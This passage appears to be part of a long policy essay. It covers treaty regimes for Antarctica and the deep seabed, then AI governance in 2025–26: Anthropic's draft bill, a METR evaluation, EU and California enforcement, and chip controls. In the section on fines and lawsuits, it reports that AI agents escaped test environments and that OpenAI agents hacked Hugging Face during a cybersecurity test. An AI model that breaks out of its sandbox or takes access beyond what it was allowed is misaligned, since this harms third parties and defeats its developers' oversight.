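Only Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic gained consultative status between 1991 and 2025. Canada and Belarus have both applied in recent years, but neither had succeeded by the end of the 2025 meeting in Milan. The formal test is whether an applicant does substantial research in Antarctica. Belarus has a station there, while Canada has a long record of polar science but no year-round Antarctic station. The applications also became entangled with the war in Ukraine, in which Canada supports Ukraine and Belarus supports Russia. Because the treaty does not define "substantial" and each existing member can withhold agreement, a member can block a qualified applicant over its political alliances.

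Outsiders have found it hard to tell which reasons prevailed because the negotiations are closed. Walters (2026), in *Antarctica’s 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, reports that the minutes of the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima came out less than a month after it ended, possibly faster than ever. Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pushed for this. The Netherlands and South Korea gained consultative status only around 1990, which suggests that newer members can change how a closed group works.

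Consultative parties may inspect one another's stations at any time, as a Japanese team did at South Africa's in 2010. But sanctions are weak, because the treaty provides no fines and a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it agrees. The system does better at sharing benefits and burdens, at least for minerals, because the founding states have not mined deposits they might have taken.

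### The common heritage of the seabed

Potato-sized lumps called polymetallic nodules lie on the deep ocean floor, especially in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. They contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Because they take millions of years to form, the nodules one miner removes are permanently lost to everyone else.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea places the seabed beyond national jurisdiction under the International Seabed Authority. No state may claim this seabed, and members must share its benefits fairly. The Convention also provided for the Enterprise, an international company that would mine on behalf of humanity. A company that wants to explore for nodules normally has to identify enough seabed for two mines. The Authority reserves one of the two areas for the Enterprise or developing countries, which gives countries without research ships a stake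 in the best-surveyed ground.

Developing countries had used their numbers at the UN to win much of this. The final vote was 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions and the United States voting against. President Ronald Reagan's administration objected to limits on production, to the compulsory sale of mining technology, and to a decision-making system that did not give the United States influence in proportion to its interests. It also objected that members could later change the seabed rules without US consent.

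The Convention was a package in which some states accepted seabed rules they disliked to secure free passage for their navies, while others accepted free passage to secure the seabed rules. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the Convention's rules on navigation, which he regarded as existing custom, and claimed an economic zone extending 200 nautical miles from the coast. His government kept the parts it liked without accepting the seabed rules in return. Poorer countries could do little to punish it, because they wanted open sea lanes too.

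### What the rich states won in 1994

Other industrial countries also stayed away, so the seabed system had few members that could pay for it or mine anything. The Convention was due to take effect in November 1994. That July, UN members adopted an agreement that changed the seabed rules "to address certain difficulties raised by developed countries", as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) puts it. The table lists some of the main changes.

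| Subject | Under the 1982 text | Since the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Limits to protect countries that mine the same metals on land | No such limits |
| Technology | Miners might have to sell theirs to the Enterprise or developing countries | No such duty |
| The Enterprise | Members help to finance its first mine | It starts with joint ventures, and members need not finance a mine |
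| Council decisions | Large majorities or consensus, depending on the subject | Blocs of consumers, investors and exporters can each block most important decisions |

The 36-member Council makes most decisions about mining. It includes blocs of four major consumers or importers of the metals, four major investors in seabed mining, and four major exporters. Three members of any of these blocs can stop a substantive decision. Developing countries elected to the Council's other seats form another bloc, which can also stop one. The agreement also entitles the state that had the world's largest economy in November 1994, the United States, to a seat among the consumers if it joins.

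The rule for approving a mine is more lopsided. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that also includes a majority in every bloc. If 34 of the 36 members vote against the plan but two of the four investors vote for it, the plan goes ahead, because the other two investors are only half of their bloc. A country with no plans to mine may sit on the Council for years without being able to block a mining plan.

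Poor countries gained something from the compromise, because most industrial states joined. The Authority now has 172 member states as well as the European Union, the Cook Islands, Niue and Palestine. A smaller regime with generous promises and no money might have been worth less to poor countries. Members had changed the rules to suit the United States, but it still did not join. It signed the 1994 agreement, and presidents of both parties supported ratification, but the Senate never gave its consent, which requires two thirds of the senators voting.

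### Go-it-alone power

In *Ruling the World*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that some states voluntarily join arrangements that leave them worse off than they were before those arrangements existed. In his account, they stay because the winners have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of the winners would still benefit if the losers left.

Suppose a weak state gets a payoff of 30 under the status quo. Several stronger states then set up a new regime without it, which cuts its payoff to 10. They offer it membership, which is worth 15. The figures for the stronger states are invented to complete the example.

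| Situation | Stronger states get | Weak state gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old status quo | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| The others leave, and the weak state stays out | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| The others leave, and the weak state joins them | 70 | 15 | 85 |

The weak state joins because it gets 15 by joining and only 10 by staying out, but it started with 30. Comparing joining with staying out shows a gain of 5 and misses the loss of 15. The total has grown, and the stronger states could return the missing 15 and still have 55, more than they started with. They don't need to, because the weak state will join anyway.

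Gruber's argument depends on the stronger states getting 65 without the weak one, as in the second row. If they would get only 45, they would be worse off than before, and the weak state could refuse to join and expect them to stay. The stronger states also first push the weak state's outside option down from 30 to 10, unlike in the irrigation canal example, where the outside option stays fixed while the farmers bargain.

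Gruber's main cases were European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), he argued that the Mexican and Canadian governments "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" NAFTA but joined without being bullied, because they feared that their neighbours would go ahead without them. In *Rethinking the Rational Foundations of Supranational Governance* (1999), he also argued that supranational institutions can help protect the new status quo from opponents who might later be able to undo it.

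Cafruny (2001), reviewing *Ruling the World*, describes this as a challenge to both of the field's main schools, which tended to assume that cooperation benefits everyone who signs. Richard Rosecrance was more critical in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praising Gruber's insight into why states join but disputing his explanation for the growth of international institutions. Go-it-alone power is also hard to measure. A government may say it dislikes a treaty to get better terms, or may change its mind about free trade because new people are in office. To show go-it-alone power, a researcher needs evidence of what the government preferred before the others moved and how much it expected to lose by being left behind.

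By that standard, the 1994 seabed agreement is a doubtful case. Nobody could mine nodules at a profit in the 1980s, with or without the Authority, so the industrial states could not take much away from the others by acting alone. They could refuse to pay or join, which gave them ordinary bargaining strength. Mining outside the Authority would be different because it would remove minerals that other countries hoped to share.

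### Trump's executive order and the race to apply

That possibility became more serious in March 2025, when The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under the US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which predates the Convention. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral action would violate international law.

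On 24 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up exploration licences and mining permits in areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. His order, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025), gives as its main reasons the need for minerals that foreign adversaries do not control and China's growing influence over the seabed. It also calls for a report on whether an international mechanism for sharing the benefits would be feasible. If the United States built such a mechanism, other countries might receive some money under American rules, which would be close to the 15 in Gruber's example.

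The US government can argue that it never accepted the Convention and that its own statute is valid. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) notes that the statute is valid domestic law but its standing under international law is disputed. In July 2026, the Authority's members unanimously defended its exclusive right to regulate mining on the international seabed. Supporters of mining can also point out that the Authority has had three decades to write its rules for commercial mining and has not finished.

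Applications moved quickly after the order. In January 2026 the US regulator, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit in a single process. In June another firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., announced that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance", according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026). By October companies were seeking areas under US law that rivalled the Authority's licences in size, Mongabay reports in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026).

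NOAA has also certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first such certification since Trump took office, but certification is not a permit. Marine Technology News reported in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) that the company expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December. NOAA had announced none by early December. No company has yet begun commercial mining of the deep seabed.

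These applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of the areas set aside for the Enterprise, roughly the size of Austria. The African Group, Russia, China and others protested at the Authority's July meeting. The reserved areas were the most tangible benefit that poorer countries kept in 1994. Their value is still uncertain, because the Enterprise has no mine and may never have one. But if American companies remove the nodules, the Enterprise will lose the chance to mine them, and nobody has offered it anything in return.

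### The Authority and its own contractor

The Authority cannot sanction the United States, but it has contracts with two other subsidiaries of The Metals Company, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining. In July 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether they were still meeting their obligations. The companies took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in June 2026, complaining that the process was unfair. On 18 July the tribunal's seabed chamber ruled that the inquiry could continue but that the Authority must respect the companies' rights. The Authority replied that the inquiry "remains in effect", as Ocean Mining Intel reported in *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders* (2026).

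Two days after the ruling, the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract. France, Germany and several other members insisted that the extension would not prejudge the inquiry. This position is defensible because an authority that punishes a company before hearing its case can be accused of acting arbitrarily. But it also means that more than a year after the announcement, the corporate group had lost nothing at the Authority. Greenpeace (2026) argues that the subsidiary's revised sponsorship agreement with Nauru shows it had prepared for unlawful mining. At the July meeting, the group also told the Council that data collected under the Authority's contract had informed the American applications. If so, the company used its work under the shared regime to compete with that regime.

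Carvalho's main remedy is to finish the mining code. Complete rules would make going outside the Authority "a less attractive option for companies", she told reporters, according to Eco-Business's *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency*. Banks and customers should be more willing to accept a mining title that nearly every country recognises than one from Washington alone. But a US permit and a contract with the Authority offer a right to the same nodules, so companies can play one off against the other, and in its haste to finish the code the Authority may feel pressure to lower its royalties or environmental standards to keep them.

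The code was still incomplete after the July session, and the Council will resume work on it in March 2027. In March 2026 the members had not settled how to share benefits, who would be liable for damage or how to pay for environmental harm (JD Supra, *Deep sea mining in 2026*, 2026). A quick compromise on these questions could be hard to undo.

American courts may be a stronger check than the Authority. On 30 September 2026 two conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification, alleging that the agency had not released the documents the public needed to comment (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A related dispute concerns waters off American Samoa, which are under US control and outside the Authority's jurisdiction. The government auctioned two mining leases there on 19 November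 despite strong local opposition, three days after a court ordered a fuller study of the risks to endangered species (Wieffering, *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa*, 2026).

These courts apply American law, so they can require NOAA to publish its documents but will not necessarily protect the Enterprise's share. A country such as Ghana would have to hope that an American environmental group's case also served its interests.

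### Do many forums help the strong?

*The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), by the lawyer Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs, argues that powerful states benefit from having many separate international bodies and work to keep them separate. It describes three ways this happens.

Narrow agreements make it harder for weak states to build coalitions across subjects. A country that cares most about fish and one that cares most about minerals can support each other if one negotiation covers both subjects, but not if each has its own treaty and meeting. Overlapping bodies with unclear boundaries are also hard to join up again. Since this fragmentation looks accidental, the states that did most to create it can avoid responsibility for the results. Benvenisti and Downs conclude that powerful states can break the rules opportunistically without endangering the whole system, and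 that only they can change it.

The Law of the Sea fits the first of these mechanisms closely. Its negotiators deliberately combined navigation, fishing and minerals to make such trades possible, and Reagan then separated them. It fits the claim about intention less well, because the United States could escape the seabed rules by staying out of the existing international body, without creating a new one. Antarctica has its own treaty because of rival territorial claims and the Cold War. The treaty's founders could not have planned in 1959 to keep Antarctica apart from a seabed regime that did not yet exist, but they did resist moving it to the UN once Malaysia asked.

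Formal consent does not rebut the charge. Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent*, quote the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared most states' consent to that of people upgrading a computer's operating system. They can refuse, but then their system no longer works with everyone else's. Gruber's weak state is in the same position when it accepts 15.

Defenders of having many forums reply that weak states can use them too. Benvenisti and Downs acknowledge that many scholars think competition among institutions promotes integration and even democratisation. Malaysia had no vote on Antarctic governance, but it had one at the UN, and its campaign coincided with the widest opening of the Antarctic Treaty system to new members. At a UN ocean conference in Lisbon in 2022, Palau launched an alliance for a moratorium on deep-sea mining, and Fiji and Samoa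 were among the first to join. Forty-six countries, about a quarter of the Authority's members, now want a moratorium or a pause. Their opposition has made a first mine politically harder to approve, though a coalition of that size would still struggle to meet the Council's requirements for rejecting one.

Nauru's case is harder to classify because the forum gave an opening to both a weak state and a foreign company. In 2021 Nauru, a state of about 12,000 people, set the timetable for the whole Authority by invoking a clause that gave the Council two years to finish the mining code. Nauru stood to earn money as the sponsor of a Metals Company subsidiary. The deadline passed in 2023 without a code. The Centre for Community & Oceanic Law, an observer at the Authority, sees threats to the regime from within as well as from outside, and has asked members to reflect on the episode together with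 Trump's order.

As with village landowners and labourers, the outcome depends on who has the means to use each forum and what that forum can enforce. Developing countries win most easily where every state has one vote, as at the UN. In the 1980s the industrial states responded by relying on national mining laws and recognising one another's claims. They later secured a Council at the International Seabed Authority in which investment and consumption count towards representation. Both sides used the forums that suited them, but the industrial states' efforts changed the binding rules.

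The balance of power could shift as other countries grow richer. The legal scholar Burke-White argues that rising powers are already pressing their own views of sovereignty in a legal order with several hubs, though he thinks the United States still stands to benefit from it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects any new international order to come from cooperation among middle powers, regional institutions, or networks of officials, companies and campaign groups. Middle powers are not the weakest states, and China's interest in the seabed may be as different from Ghana's as America's is.

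Middle powers have some leverage over the American plans. The Metals Company relies on Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore contractor, for the technology to bring nodules to the surface. Switzerland and the Netherlands are both members of the Authority, and Greenpeace argues that the work would be unlawful, citing a legal opinion commissioned by its Dutch branch. If either government stopped Allseas from participating, a US permit would be much less useful to The Metals Company until it found another ship.

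## Restraint among AI companies and governments in 2025 and 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interpreted its terms as an instruction for the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

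No world authority decides how fast anyone may develop AI, so restraint depends on company policies, national and state laws, courts and outside evaluators. AI companies face incentives like those of the herders on Hardin's pasture. A company that moves faster keeps most of the profit while everyone shares the risk of a serious accident, and a company that slows down alone bears most of the loss. AI is not strictly a common-pool resource, however, because one company's better model does not leave less AI for the others.

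*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a polycentric system in which people, governments, companies and the more autonomous AI systems check one another. The proposal relies on the institutions of liberal democracies and leaves authoritarian states for a separate inquiry. This is a large gap because competition with China is one of the main reasons American developers give for not stopping development.

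### A bill from a company it would regulate

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

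Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the companies' models, and they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The law would also override some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's version was much weaker and arguably made dangerous models harder to stop than under current law. He also feared that a weak law would delay a stronger one. The draft set no standards for evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest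 price. The ban on payment by results would not prevent this, because an evaluator who finds too many problems can still lose the next contract.

The damage thresholds in Anthropic's draft match those in California's AI laws. In SB 53, the California law on advanced AI, they help define the risks that developers must assess and disclose, while in the draft they mark the point at which the government may step in. If a model had a 2 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion, ten times the threshold, but a judge might not consider a 2 percent chance imminent.

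Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the company had promoted these ideas for months and that policymakers wanted to see them as a bill. Anthropic shared the draft with a few congressional offices already working on the subject. Cimino said the draft left out some things the company wanted in law, partly because its newest ideas were not ready. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes Cimino in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains, and that a weak draft becomes a starting point for compromise.

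Anthropic's position on state laws is more consistent than it may look. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI development would not pause until the federal government acted. Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that in June 2026 the company asked Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one. Both statements are compatible with overriding some state laws if the federal law is rigorous, but the critics complained that this one was not.

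After the leak, Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay on 30 November, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. He also wrote that government agencies, or organisations they license, should test models, and that government should be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release. These principles meet several of the critics' main objections, although an essay commits Anthropic to less than a revised bill would.

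### Capture, lobbying and expertise

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), define regulatory capture as regulation that consistently serves an industry instead of the public because of the industry's own intent and action. Showing that a company got its way is therefore not enough to establish capture. A researcher also has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry deliberately caused the change.

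Anthropic's draft does not meet that test because it has not become law. It is evidence of lobbying by a company with a large financial interest in the result. Stronger evidence of capture would be a record showing that lawmakers favoured licensed evaluators, then dropped the idea after meeting with the companies, without a good public reason.

Anthropic knows more than most congressional offices about how companies test models, and a law written without that knowledge could easily require useless checks. The better-educated members of a forest committee are often useful for the same reason. But lawmakers who rely on a company to explain which safeguards are practical may not notice when it leaves out an expensive one.

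Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research and 9 information management. Agenda-setting resembles the framing power that Morrison and colleagues describe on the Great Barrier Reef, and it is harder to trace than a draft bill. The interviews don't measure how often these channels change a law.

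Critics also accuse Anthropic of capture for opposite reasons. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting startups. A year later, safety advocates complained that Anthropic's bill was too weak. Both complaints could be right, since a large company can benefit from paperwork that small rivals cannot afford and from limits on the government's power to stop a release. But an accusation of capture means little unless the accuser says which rule the company changed and who lost by it.

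### An evaluator who needed permission

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

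METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On METR's main measure, a scale that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

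These findings depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company gave METR data that outsiders normally never see, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the redacted material.

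Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is commercially convenient but also a serious concern, because publishing a faster way to build AI could make the race harder to slow. It is a less persuasive reason for refusing to share the information confidentially with a public body. On 27 November the chair of a British parliamentary committee, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. She did not explain why the committee could not read the material in private.

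METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

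On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's work may have influenced the timing, but companies preparing to sell shares also have a legal duty to tell investors about important risks. Securities law, though meant to protect shareholders, was therefore another source of scrutiny.

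The inspectors in the Ethiopian forest trial could warn or dismiss a leader who abused the position, but METR could only publish its findings, with the redactions Anthropic required. Anthropic can also decline to invite METR back. Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let elected representatives obtain the evidence without the company's permission. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Such a law would prevent companies from avoiding scrutiny by refusing to take part, but lawmakers would still have to decide who controls redactions.

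### Fines, lawsuits and chips

Three measures from the second half of 2026 show who could impose penalties or restrictions on AI developers. The EU gained enforcement powers over AI providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). California sued OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to GPUs (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

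| Measure | Whom it affects | What it allows | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose AI models, from 2 August | Companies that offer these models in the EU | Evaluations, limits on market access, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission reportedly plans investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI |
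| California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November | OpenAI | Remedies that a court may order | No ruling |
| US chip rule, from 19 November | Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | The US government can refuse a licence for advanced chips | In force |

The EU's power over market access may matter more than its fines. A company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If it earned an extra €2 billion by moving ahead without proper safeguards and had a 50% chance of receiving the full fine, it would still expect to gain €1.4 billion. The company would find it much harder to treat the loss of its European customers as a cost of doing business, but blocking its product would also deprive the Europeans who use it.

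Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission could open its formal investigations that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU law exempts research and so does not cover this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could punish a company for the product it sells but not for an accident during development.

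California's case concerns one of these accidents. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state is trying to sanction a powerful company while the national government relies heavily on a voluntary accord, whereas Ostrom looked to larger units to correct local tyrants. The case also shows why critics care which powers a federal law would take from the states.

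The US chip rule affects Chinese AI developers, which had no part in making it. These developers had used advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. The new rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply these developers with significant computing power. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, one developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The United States can impose this restriction without accepting a similar limit on its own companies, much as a farmer at the head of a canal can reduce the flow to farmers below.

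The US government has defended its chip controls since 2022 as a way to keep advanced computing from strengthening China's military. Amodei supports three further chip-control bills and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. These are real security arguments, but the controls also help American companies keep their lead over Chinese rivals. The controls are a one-sided form of restraint, because they can slow Chinese developers regardless of how safely those developers behave, but they do nothing to slow a reckless American company.

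The controls could still support shared restraint if they gave American companies time to slow down, or if Washington offered to relax them in return for Chinese limits on AI. Amodei recommends coordinating with China on safety while keeping the controls in place. He also welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let the two countries warn each other of danger, but it would not let either penalise the other.

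### Six weeks' delay, or two to three days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

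Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave a much smaller figure. In a model from his AI forecasting organisation, the AI Futures Project, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. Lifland thought the model slightly understated the effect. The effect is small because research continues while the training run is on hold, so Anthropic can improve its methods and start in January with a better plan.

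Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A company can lose six weeks of sales from a new product even if its long-term research hardly slows. Two or three days is also a poor measure of how much the delay improved security and alignment, which was its main purpose. If Anthropic uses the time to prevent the theft of a powerful model, the delay could be worth far more than the forecast suggests. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how good the security was before and after the delay, and Anthropic holds that information.

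The same forecasters expected more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggested a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in the models. These estimated delays are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

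*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases its case for acting alone partly on what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When researchers join Anthropic because of a safety practice, they tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in adopting it. Amodei says this works almost without fail once a few recruits have done it. His evidence is his own hiring experience, and rivals can copy a practice that attracts recruits more easily than one that delays their next product. He also acknowledges that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but speeds up the whole field.

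Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He cites the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China refuses. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese companies did not slow down too, a six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

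Amodei also wants government to have the power to enforce limits on every leading company, which would reduce how far a company falls behind its rivals when it slows down. Until such a law exists, Anthropic decides how long its own delay lasts. If its security is still inadequate in January, the company can wait longer and fall further behind, or lower the standard it set for itself and begin training.

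## Unequal actors after artificial general intelligence

Anthropic's delay is due to last at least six weeks. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a much longer delay, the "long reflection", in which humanity would wait perhaps tens of thousands of years before making choices it cannot undo. It would come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most work at or above human level, when people might be able to settle other star systems or redesign their own minds. Post-AGI actors here are the states, companies, coalitions and AI systems that command such AI, and some may be far stronger than others.

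### Ten thousand years of holding back

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early interviews in which MacAskill described the idea. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. Then perhaps ten billion people, with far better knowledge and help from AI, would work out what is valuable before committing to any one future. MacAskill's main reason is that thoughtful people in the past were confident about things we now find abominable, as Aristotle was about slavery, so we are probably making serious mistakes too. A wait of 10,000 years would also be short for a civilisation that lasts a billion years, equivalent to about seven hours in an 80-year life.

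The philosopher Toby Ord took up the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, he imagines that humanity has secured its long-term potential and has time to consider what it truly desires. *Long reflection*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, places this period after humanity has greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe and before it fulfils its potential.

Someone has to prevent irreversible choices until people can decide together. An actor that sends self-replicating machines to the nearest thousand stars, or builds an AI army to enforce one creed forever, takes options away from everyone else. The energy and minerals of space also resemble a common-pool resource, because an actor that moves early gains territory while everyone loses the chance to decide together.

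MacAskill left open how to organise and enforce the reflection. In a polycentric version, many states, companies and perhaps AI systems would restrain themselves and monitor one another, with no world authority above them. His concern about fixing values too early supports this version. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of his 2022 book, cites world government as an example of something that could preserve one set of values for an extremely long time.

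*Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends markets and democracy as ways to govern the far future. It argues that people who write about the far future make too little use of economics, political science, law and public choice, the study of how officials' own interests shape policy. Its test case is the long reflection. A public-choice economist would ask how the guardians of a ten-thousand-year wait might use their position.

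### How a leader could outgrow everyone else

Mutual restraint depends on members staying close enough in strength to check one another. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives an economic reason to doubt that they will. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI and robots do the work, an economy can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so growth may keep speeding up and a leading country may pull further ahead. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

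If growth does speed up in this way, and each country relies on its own resources, the larger economy pulls ahead because it is larger. Davidson uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Take two economies of 60 and 40. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller one has reached only 100, and the larger one's share of the total has risen from 60 percent to 86 percent. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

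Trade can reverse the result, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If everyone had the same technology, the countries that produce the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

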